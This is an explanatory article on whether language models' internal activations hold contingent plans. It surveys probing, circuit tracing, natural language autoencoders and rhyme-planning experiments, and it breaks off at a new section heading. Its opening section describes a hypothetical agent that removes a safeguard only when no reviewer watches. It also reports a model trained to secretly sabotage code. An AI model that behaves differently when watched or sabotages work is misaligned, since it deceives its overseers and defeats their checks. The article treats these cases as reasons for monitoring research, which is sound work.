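# Detecting Contingent Plans in Neural Network Activations

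## What would count as a contingent plan inside a neural network?

A contingent plan has a branch, or course of action, for each possible answer to an open question. For example, a driver might plan to continue along a road if it is clear and take the bridge if it is flooded. Engineers have written explicit contingent plans into software and robots for decades. Trained neural networks have no such visible structure, so researchers have to look for plans in the numbers a network computes on its way to an output. Detecting a contingent plan there would mean showing that the network holds several branches before settling on one, and that each branch depends on the answer to the open question.

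A language model working as a coding agent has changed a piece of software and started the test suite, but the result has not come back yet. If the tests pass, it will merge the change into the shared code, and if they fail, it will revert (undo) the change. The transcript so far contains the edit and the test command, but nothing about merging or reverting. The network may already represent both branches, or it may represent neither and work out what to do once the result appears. The agent acts the same way in both cases, so an observer who sees only its actions cannot tell which is happening.

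People who monitor AI systems have a practical reason to look for plans in a model's activations. They can read what the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer, but they cannot read a plan that never reaches the text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn that unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting an external monitor. There is some evidence that internal states can reveal what a model leaves unwritten. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes internal patterns in Claude that each correspond to a word and can be active without the model writing that word. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports that in one model Anthropic had secretly trained to sabotage code, the patterns for "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of ordinary coding answers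 whose text looked unremarkable.

A plan is harder to detect when part of it depends on a condition that has not yet occurred. Suppose an agent has an unwritten plan to leave a safeguard in place while a reviewer reads its logs, and to remove it otherwise. While the reviewer is there, the agent's output matches that of a harmless agent, and behavioural tests find nothing unless they happen to include a case with no reviewer. Reading the activations might reveal the unused branch of the plan, but only if the network stores it in advance. If the network works out its response only when the condition arises, finding no such branch gives little reassurance.

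### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampler picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the model runs again.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-J-6B, an open model used in one of the early experiments below, has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Researchers call the vector at one layer and one token position an activation, or a hidden state. The components of a layer add their results to this vector rather than overwriting it, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. The main components are attention heads, which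 use the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses only the vector at the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into next-token probabilities.

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026) uses this fact to trace data through applications built on language models. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the activation at the fiftieth token can depend only on the first fifty tokens. In the coding example, the activations up to the moment of waiting are therefore the same whether the tests later pass or fail. Because later positions can use what earlier ones computed, a plan, if there is one, need not be in the most recent token's vector. It could be stored several positions back, for example at the end of the command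 that started the tests, until a later position retrieves it through attention.

### Probes, features and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from another network's activations. For the coding agent, they might record activations just before the test result arrives in thousands of sessions, label each recording with what the agent did next, train a simple classifier on them, and test it on new sessions. If the classifier beats chance, the activations carry information about the later action. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), credits probing work between 2016 and 2019 with a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but adds that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from finding information there. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6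 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, even though the task needs no planning.

A feature is a direction in activation space, or a learned unit, that responds to one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". Networks represent more features in a vector than it has dimensions, so the individual numbers in the vector rarely have a clear meaning. To address this, researchers train a second network to represent the activation using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Hanna and Ameisen use a transcoder, a type of second network that approximates one MLP. They label each of its units based on the inputs that activate it most and the vocabulary items it makes more or less likely, but these labels are human interpretations and can be wrong.

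Researchers use interventions to test whether a network's output depends on what its activations represent. They change an activation while the network runs and observe the effect on the output. They can delete a feature (ablation), copy in an activation from a different run (patching), or add a direction that pushes the network towards a concept (steering). The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts a feature as scientifically useful only if it passes this kind of causal validation. For the coding agent, a probe might show that the activations contain "revert", but it would take an intervention to show that the agent's later reverting depends on that representation.

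### The plan as a tree

Classical AI planning, which computes sequences of actions from explicit problem descriptions, has an exact definition of a contingent plan. In *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, Brafman and Shani (2014) describe a planning problem by a set of propositions, a set of actions, a formula φ for the possible starting states, and a goal. A contingent plan is a tree with nodes labeled with actions and edges labeled with observations. The agent performs the action at the root, makes an observation, follows the matching edge to the next node, and repeats. The tree solves the problem if it leads to the goal from every starting state that φ allows.

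Their running example is a four-by-four grid that an agent has to cross from one corner to the opposite one. Two monsters sit beside the diagonal, each in one of two possible squares, so there are four possible worlds. The agent cannot see the monsters but can smell them from a neighbouring square, so a safe plan has to send it different ways depending on what it smells. The tree for the coding agent is much smaller. Its root is "run the tests", with a "pass" edge leading to "merge" and a "fail" edge leading to "revert".

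The planning literature also describes the main alternative to a stored tree, which is replanning. Complete trees can become prohibitively large, so Brafman and Shani's own planner does not build one. It picks one possible state of the world, plans as if the observations will match that state, and plans again when an observation contradicts the guess. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, make the same distinction between solvers that build the whole conditional tree beforehand and replanners that assume, act and revise. A replanner stores only one path at a time but can still act correctly after every observation, so good conditional behaviour is not evidence of a stored tree. Replanning seems like the natural default for a transformer, because the network runs again for each new token, and a word like "failed" in the test output may be enough for it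 to produce "revert".

### Four things the waiting agent might hold

We can use these concepts to state what the activations would have to contain, just before the test result, for each of four increasingly strong claims to be true.

In the weakest case, the network holds **one planned continuation**. Its activations represent merging, and this representation will later help produce the merge command, but they don't represent reverting. If the tests fail, the network computes its response from the new tokens, as a replanner would. Deleting the "merge" representation might therefore disrupt the agent's behavior after the tests pass, but should make little difference after they fail.

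The network might instead hold **a set of candidates**. The set would include both "merge" and "revert", but not actions that make no sense here, such as deleting the whole project. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "branch-aware" for planners that maintain several plausible futures before committing to one. But mere association is easily mistaken for a set of candidates. The words "merge" and "revert" appear together in nearly all writing about shared code, so a network might activate both whenever that subject comes up. To count as a candidate, "revert" should be an action that the agent may still take and that the representation helps it take.

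**A probability distribution over futures** adds weights, such as 80 per cent for merging and 20 per cent for reverting. The planning literature treats models with and without such weights as different kinds. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) notes that contingent planning represents uncertainty as a set of possible states, while related models called POMDPs (partially observable Markov decision processes) use probabilities. A distribution over futures covers whole outcomes that may be many tokens away, so it differs from the next-token distribution that every language model outputs. The next token might be a line break whichever future follows.

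**A contingent plan** contains the pairing of each branch with the answer that selects it: "pass" with "merge", and "fail" with "revert". It need not contain any probabilities. What sets it apart from a distribution comes out in a line of arithmetic. The probability that the agent merges is

P(merge) = P(pass) × P(merge | pass) + P(fail) × P(merge | fail).

Suppose a probe reads off a probability of 0.8 for merging. An agent that expects the tests to pass with probability 0.8, and will merge exactly when they do, gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. An agent that ignores the tests and merges four times in five gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8. An agent that expects a pass with probability 0.2 and merges only when the tests fail gives 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. These agents will respond in very different ways when the test result comes in. The distribution over actions is therefore not enough to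 recover which action an agent pairs with each result, even though that pairing and the chance of a pass are enough to compute the distribution.

Finding features for every part of a plan would not be enough either. The perverse agent may have active features for "pass", "fail", "merge" and "revert", just as the sensible one does. The two agents differ in which action they pair with which result. A test for this pairing has to change either the pairing or the condition, and check whether the choice of branch changes accordingly.

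A contingent plan must be present in the network's activations at the point in the run being examined. A disposition in the weights to revert after failures is not enough. If such dispositions counted, every competent network would hold a contingent plan for every input it might ever meet, and the term would be useless. Instructions in the prompt complicate this. If the user has written "merge if the tests pass, otherwise revert", the activations over those words will encode the rule, and the network can retrieve it at later positions. The network then holds something with the form of a contingent plan, but the user wrote it, and a probe that finds it may have detected little more than the prompt. Prompts that leave the policy unstated are a better test.

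### Three ways for the question to be open

The question that determines which branch the plan follows can be unresolved for quite different reasons, and what an experiment can show depends on the reason.

Often **the answer arrives later in the text**, as with the test result, a user's reply, or the content of a web page the agent has just requested. Activations before that point can contain the answer only as a guess. This is the cleanest case for an experimenter, who can run the same beginning once with a pass and once with a failure. The earlier activations are identical in the two runs, so any difference in what the agent does must come from the result and how the network handles it.

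The answer may also depend on **a random draw during sampling**. Suppose that, before it starts the tests, the agent gives "quick" and "full" equal probability as the next word in its command, and everything afterwards depends on which word is chosen. The sampler, which is not part of the network, makes that choice using the probabilities the network computes. Here too the experimenter can hold the activations fixed and force each word in turn. If the sampler always takes the most probable token, the answer no longer depends on a random draw.

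In other cases, the prompt settles the answer to a question, but **the network has not yet computed it**. For example, the context might already contain an eight-hundred-line test log with a single failure somewhere in the middle. At the tenth layer, or at the position where the log ends, the network may not have worked out the answer, so "merge" and "revert" may both be active. The experimenter cannot change the answer without changing the log, which also changes the activations. A capable probe could also pick up traces of the log and compute the answer from them. Several alternatives at an early layer may also be only an intermediate stage of a computation that finishes a few layers later.

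A neural network could hold a contingent plan even though its weights and the prompt fix every activation. Brafman and Shani assume that actions and observations are deterministic, so each starting state leads along exactly one path through the planning tree. The tree still has other branches because the planner lacks a piece of information. Similarly, the prompt fixes what the coding agent's activations contain while it waits, and they might contain a response to a failure that never comes.

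When the prompt already answers a question, researchers can still study how the network represents and organises that information, and whether it uses it. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a framework for studying representations of possible futures in language models, grants that the complete input constrains the activations that follow, so nobody expects them to contain information that was missing from the input. But the same information can be represented in different ways. A map and a list of coordinates can carry the same information, though it is easier to see on the map that two roads meet. Sion also cautions that an activation from before the output may still come after the decision. The coding agent might commit to merging, whatever the test result, long before the tests finish, and activations from the waiting period would then come after its decision.

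### How the decoding of later tokens began

Research on what activations reveal about later text started with a simpler question than branching. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the coming text they could recover from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B. In one method, they ran the model on "Madison Square Garden is located in", which it continues with "New York City", and transplanted the hidden state at "in" into a run on an unrelated sentence such as "Tell me something about". If the second run produces "New York City", the transplanted state must have carried information about more than the next word. Generic sentences worked poorly for this, and the researchers got the best results when they trained a short artificial prompt to draw the information out.

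With that prompt, Pal and colleagues predicted the token after the next one with more than 48 per cent accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that used only counts of adjacent tokens. Accuracy was highest at the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the immediate next token was highest at the last layer. The method's accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26 per cent when that confidence was below 30 per cent to 95 per cent when it was above 90. This is discouraging for detecting contingent plans, because the method worked worst when the model was least sure of its next token. It was also built to recover only one continuation. The results are therefore evidence for at most the weakest of the four states, and even that would require a representation that serves the later word and does not merely predict it.

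Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why activations at one position contain information that is useful at later ones. Under pre-caching, the network computes things that don't help at the current position but will help later. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it computes only what serves the current token, and this happens to be useful later too. Normally, a prediction error at one position also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions it drew on, which is how a network can learn to prepare. To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues trained models with that signal blocked, which they called myopic training. The performance gap between myopic and ordinary models measures how much preparation matters.

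They first built an artificial task in which preparation pays. Each position n brings a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, and the model has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ.

If the switch is off, the model repeats the current number. If it is on, the model needs the sines of the ten previous numbers, and it can have them ready efficiently by computing each sine when its number arrives. The ordinary models learned to do this. With the switch on 30 per cent of the time, their scaled error was 0.0030, against 1.03 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. In the rarest setting, the switch is on one time in a hundred, so a given sine has roughly a 90 per cent chance of never being needed. The ordinary models still did far better than the myopic ones (0.096 against 1.10). This shows that a transformer can learn to prepare for a contingency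 that will probably not occur. But the stored sine is an ingredient for a possible later output, and it need not be stored with the condition for its use, since the weights can apply that condition when the switch arrives.

Results on ordinary language, by contrast, favour the breadcrumbs explanation. The standard version of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, had a loss of 3.28 (lower is better). A myopic version had a loss of 3.40, and a version cut off from all earlier positions had 5.33. The myopic version therefore kept most of the benefit of earlier computation without being trained to prepare for later positions. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as model size increased.

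A later study makes it even harder to interpret the decoding results as planning. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that pre-caching does matter for language, since myopic models trained on children's stories had a markedly higher loss (3.29 against 2.53). They then estimated whether each feature in the two-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 2 mainly affects the next token or later ones. A decoder trained to predict tokens up to five places ahead relied less on the features that mainly affect later tokens. So the network prepares some features for later use, but a decoder of future tokens mostly draws on other features. This result comes from one small model and should not be extended to the largest ones without a test, because Wu and colleagues saw pre-caching grow with model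 size. Still, a decoded future word is not by itself evidence of a plan, and Hanna and Ameisen accordingly reserve the term for a representation that causes the later word and shapes the words leading up to it.

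## What do the "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude show?

The best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead meets this causal standard, and it involves more than one candidate word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

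A model could arrive at "rabbit" by writing a plausible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to find two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, meeting at the last word.

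### Tracing a word back through the network

To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in full. It starts with a cross-layer transcoder, which covers the MLPs of all layers together. Each feature reads the activation at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. At layer ℓ, with x(ℓ) as the model's activation, a(ℓ) as the feature values and ŷ(ℓ) as the imitated MLP output,

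a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

The W terms are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for using many features at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which typically only about a hundred are active at one token position.

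Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a "replacement model", which is only a rough copy. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. For any single prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and freeze the attention patterns at the values from the original run. The copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

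A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t).

Here a(s) is the value of the earlier feature and w(s→t) is the weight that connects it to the later one on this prompt. An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and these effects as arrows. The researchers compute it backwards from an output word, discard the nodes with little influence on that word, and group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the "Texas" features for "California" ones in Claude itself, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

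Two limitations of the method make alternatives harder to find. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows that information moved from one position to another, but not why. The graph also leaves out inactive features by default, so if the network had represented a possible ending and then suppressed it, the researchers would miss it unless they already knew which feature to look for.

### Two candidate words at the line break

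Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back and found that much of the path ran through the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These activated features for whole words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The word features then fed into features at the end of the second line that promote saying "rabbit".

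Before the model had written any of the second line, features for two suitable rhymes were active, though only one of the words would appear. To test whether these features affected the line, the researchers changed them at the newline. They suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which is stronger than deleting them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the new ending as "a powerful habit". When the researchers injected a "green" feature that they had found in a different poem, the model wrote a line ending in "green". Anthropic notes that this line made sense but no longer rhymed.

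To test whether adding "green" at any position would make the model more likely to write "green", the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline, the only position where the planning features are active. This is evidence against such a general effect and suggests that later positions retrieve the rhyme from the newline.

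The planned word also shaped the words before it. A second graph, computed for "like" in the middle of the line, contains the same "rabbit" features, which promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording to suit "habit". When the model also wrote the whole line again, with 500 samples for each intervention, the sentence structure changed to fit the new ending. This backward planning is hard to explain if the model only selects a rhyme at the last word.

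The researchers then injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, it normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the "rabbit" lines counted as a success actually ends in "hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as its spelling. The test is good evidence that the newline controls the ending in many poems, but it shows little about how many candidates the model holds there by itself, because the researchers supplied the new word.

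Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder lacked features for the other planned words, or the model does not always plan. Across all the tasks they studied, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample of successes. The intervention results also depend on the choice of layers. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several and reported the one with the largest effect. They also point out that the method makes some direct effects between features almost certain to appear. Changes in what the model writes are much better evidence, and the couplet study found such changes. Hanna and Ameisen later changed the rhymes of larger open models in a similar way but did not find strong backward planning.

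### Turning an activation into English

A transcoder can only reveal concepts for which it has learned a feature, and someone has to label each feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), published by Anthropic researchers in May 2026, introduces a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. The method trains two models, both starting as copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer receives a single activation, inserted where a word would normally go, and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor is trained to recover the activation from this text alone.

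If h is the original activation, z the text and R(z) the reconstruction, the two models learn to reduce the loss

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it tries out different texts and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor does well with them.

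This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first train both models on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. They asked Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, including which tokens it would expect next, so the verbalizer learned from the start to list likely continuations. It is also a copy of a model that can find rhymes on its own. For both reasons, a list of possible endings for the couplet in the verbalizer's text is weak evidence that the activation contained that list.

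### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same couplet to Claude Opus 4.6, a later and larger model, which also ended it with "rabbit". At the newline, the verbalizer's text included possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit" and "For that is the habit of a rabbit". It also quoted a phrase that is not in the prompt, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer."

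To test the text, the researchers edited it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting activations, Δ, gave them a direction for steering. They added it to the model's own activation at the newline, at a single layer:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. From a strength of 0.5 upwards, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the ending. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings and were about equally frequent. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

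The steering worked only about half the time. Even at strengths that eliminated "rabbit", fewer than 80 per cent of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", because some of the text partly broke down, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the autoencoder was trained at the layer in which Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

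The equal rise of "mouse" and "house" is only weak evidence that the model holds both words as candidates at the same time.

The verbalizer's text mentions "rabbit" about a dozen times and "habit" only twice, and the unsteered model wrote "rabbit". If the edit had only replaced each original candidate with a new word, "mouse" should have come out well ahead of "house". The two new words also rhyme, so steering towards one could make the other more likely just because they sound alike. Replacing "rabbit" and "habit" with two words that do not rhyme would be a better test.

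Steering by edited text has a more general problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the steering might just promote any text containing "mouse", because the edited text contained that word. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the related point about the whole method that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does.

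### How often the explanations are wrong

Invented details like the white jacket are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer makes false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more often right than those about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore advises reading the texts for their themes and checking them with independent methods. Researchers can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but they have no such record for checking a claim that the model is planning to write "habit".

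*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. For each autoencoder, more than 75 per cent of the claims in its explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the input. This measure would also count a correct report of a planned word as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared. Given the same explanations, a separate model picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time, although knowing the topic may often have been enough. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

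The reconstruction score does not reliably filter out these errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, but the effect was noisy. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a true account scored better than a fluent version with one or more false claims in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. Newer versions may make fewer errors. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims with a set of extensions, some of which draw on several layers and positions. For now, the evidence for the couplet result on Opus 4.6 comes mainly from the steering, and the verbalizer's list of endings adds little.

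### Fallback, ranking or shared sound

Lindsey and colleagues interpret their result as the model "considering multiple alternatives" and suggest that it holds alternative plans in parallel. The evidence of planning is strong for "rabbit" because its features are active early, and suppressing them changes both the ending and the words leading up to it. The evidence for "habit" is weaker because the word appears in the output only after the researchers suppress "rabbit".

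One possibility is that "habit" is a fallback in case "rabbit" turns out not to fit. This would be the closest to a contingent plan, but it would require the network to respond to some sign that "rabbit" had failed. The experiment provided no such sign because the researchers suppressed "rabbit" before the line began, so the model never had to abandon a line that was going wrong.

A ranking would explain the switch more simply. If each feature makes its own word more likely and the model writes the word with the stronger feature, then weakening "rabbit" enough will produce "habit", even if the network has no information about when to use each word. Strengthening "habit" should then have much the same effect as weakening "rabbit". For the ranking to be a probability distribution over endings, the strengths would also have to match how often the model chooses each word when it samples freely.

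The two words may also be active together just because they sound alike. Few common words rhyme with "grab it", and a network that has learned which words rhyme might activate all of them without representing each as a possible ending. The attribution graph gives this some support. The researchers traced it back from "rabbit", so the "habit" features appear in it because they influence "rabbit", and Lindsey and colleagues describe the candidate words' effect on saying "rabbit" as positive. A positive effect is expected if the features share a sound but odd if "habit" is a competing plan. *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of open models, interprets its own steering as replacing the features of a whole rhyme family.

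Sound alone does not explain why the rest of the line changed to suit "habit". But the model could have chosen "habit" afresh once "rabbit" was suppressed, using the sound features that were still active. To test this, researchers could suppress "rabbit" twice, once with the "habit" features left in place and once with them set to zero. If "habit" appeared just as often both times, the model would not have needed the stored feature. The couplet study seems most likely to show shared sound and ranking working together, with sound supplying a small set of candidates and their relative strength deciding between them.

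Representing both "rabbit" and "habit" would not give the network a contingent plan, because nothing in the couplet decides between the two words. The researchers changed the candidates directly and never varied a condition that would select one of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to testing for a contingent plan in a different experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Before the answer, the verbalizer's text described the model as weighing both odd and even responses. The researchers then edited the text to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions at the end of the reward instruction. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random direction.

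Here the edit changed a condition, and the model's choice of answer changed with it. However, the prompt had already settled that condition, and the model could have worked out a new answer from the altered premise, as a replanner would. The result was also fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's choice, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

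The couplet could provide a cleaner test if the opening of the second line determined which rhyme fit. An opening such as "His hunger was like a" suits "rabbit", while one that ends in "a powerful" suits "habit". Researchers could force each opening with the newline unchanged, then repeat both runs with the "habit" features removed. If the removal disrupted the ending only after the second opening, the network would be using a stored alternative when the wording suited it. If the removal made no difference, the model would probably be finding the rhyme again from the preceding words.

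## Do other language models hold candidate rhymes and use them?

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can run similar experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The published results seem to conflict. One paper concludes that implicit planning is universal in such models, while others find little or none. At the end of a couplet's first line, a model might represent the rhyme sound or particular words that rhyme, and separating the two helps make sense of these results.

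After the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", a model might represent only the ending "-ight" as a constraint on the next line. Many words satisfy this constraint, including "night", "light" and "bright", and the model can leave the choice among them until the last word of that line. Alternatively, it might represent a set of candidate words, such as "night" and "light".

Replacing this representation with the one from a line ending in "rain" should make the next line rhyme with "rain". That should happen whether the model holds only a rhyme constraint or a set of candidate words, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Suppressing only "night" could distinguish them. If the model holds only the constraint, it has no separate representation of "night" to suppress, so its endings should change little. If it holds a set of candidates, "night" should become rarer and "light"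 more common, and the words before the rhyme should change to suit "light". Nearly all the experiments on open models swap one rhyme for another.

### Steering towards a new rhyme

The broadest set of experiments, in *What's the plan?*, covers 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers chose ten rhyme families, each a set of words that all rhyme with one another, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. To push a model from family A to family B, they computed a steering vector

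s = 1.5 × (average activation for B − average activation for A),

where each average covers 85 first lines at the same layer and token position. They added s at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and sampled 1,000 second lines for each pair of families.

When steered towards a different rhyme family, most models ended the line with a word from that family about as often as they normally rhymed. For example, given the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" without steering. When steered towards "-ain", it wrote "sun and rain" after "enduring" instead.

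To check for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. The only remaining clue to the rhyme was the wording of the rest of the second line. All the models filled in a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering pointed to the new rhyme family about as strongly as ordinary lines pointed to theirs, so the steering had also changed the words before the final one.

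Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering on the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering on the last word can work even if the model stores no plan. If the intervention makes "brick" resemble "pain" to later positions, a model that looks up that word's sound in the prompt only when it needs a rhyme will also end its line with "rain". The newline has no sound of its own, so an effect there is better evidence that the model has prepared something for the next line.

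In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced much of the effect to two attention heads. Copying only these heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run recovered 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attend to the first line's last word and the newline after it throughout the second line, but they usually affect the output only towards the end of the second line.

### Rhymes at the newline that most models do not use

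In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what they could decode at the newline with what the models used there. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word that a model would write, which came about eight tokens after the newline on average. On general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline based only on word frequency. On couplets they did far better, and the newline probes in the largest models clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest gap between the two positions grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model.

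They then patched activations between couplets. They ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and replaced its activation at one position with the activation from the same line with "fear" as the last word. They counted the patch as a success if the model's second line rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". They tested five such pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each.

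Patching the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 3 27B. A patch at layer 33 produced the new rhyme in 63 per cent of samples, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48 to 78. When Ma and Rui patched all layers at the newline together, they got the new rhyme 67 per cent of the time in this model and at most 7 per cent of the time in the other 13, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Patching the last word worked well in most of the models. In Gemma 3 27B, patches at the last word stopped working at around layer 30, just as patches at the newline began to work. By then the model had apparently copied the rhyme to the newline, and later positions read it from there.

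Attention heads copy the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Ma and Rui ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the newline to the last word. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme in 46 per cent of samples. In a stricter test, they changed only the last word's activation, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the newline, and inserted only those outputs into an ordinary run. This produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, nearly as often as replacing the whole newline activation at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

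Several models carry information about the rhyme at the newline, but only one of those Ma and Rui tested depends on it there. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar result outside poetry. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and trained probes on the activations at the prompt's last token to predict which animal it would be. For Llama 3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at nearly every layer. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all those activations with ones from a prompt that led to a different animal, the new animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases in every model they patched.

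Ma and Rui's patches test only for a rhyme family, since any word that rhymes with "fear" counts. Their probes predict particular words, but for one measure they count a prediction as correct if the right word is among the probe's top five. Those five words can't be taken as the model's own candidates, because a probe that has learned to detect "-ight" will rank "night", "light" and "bright" highly even if the activation contains nothing about any of them individually.

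### Choosing between "night" and "light"

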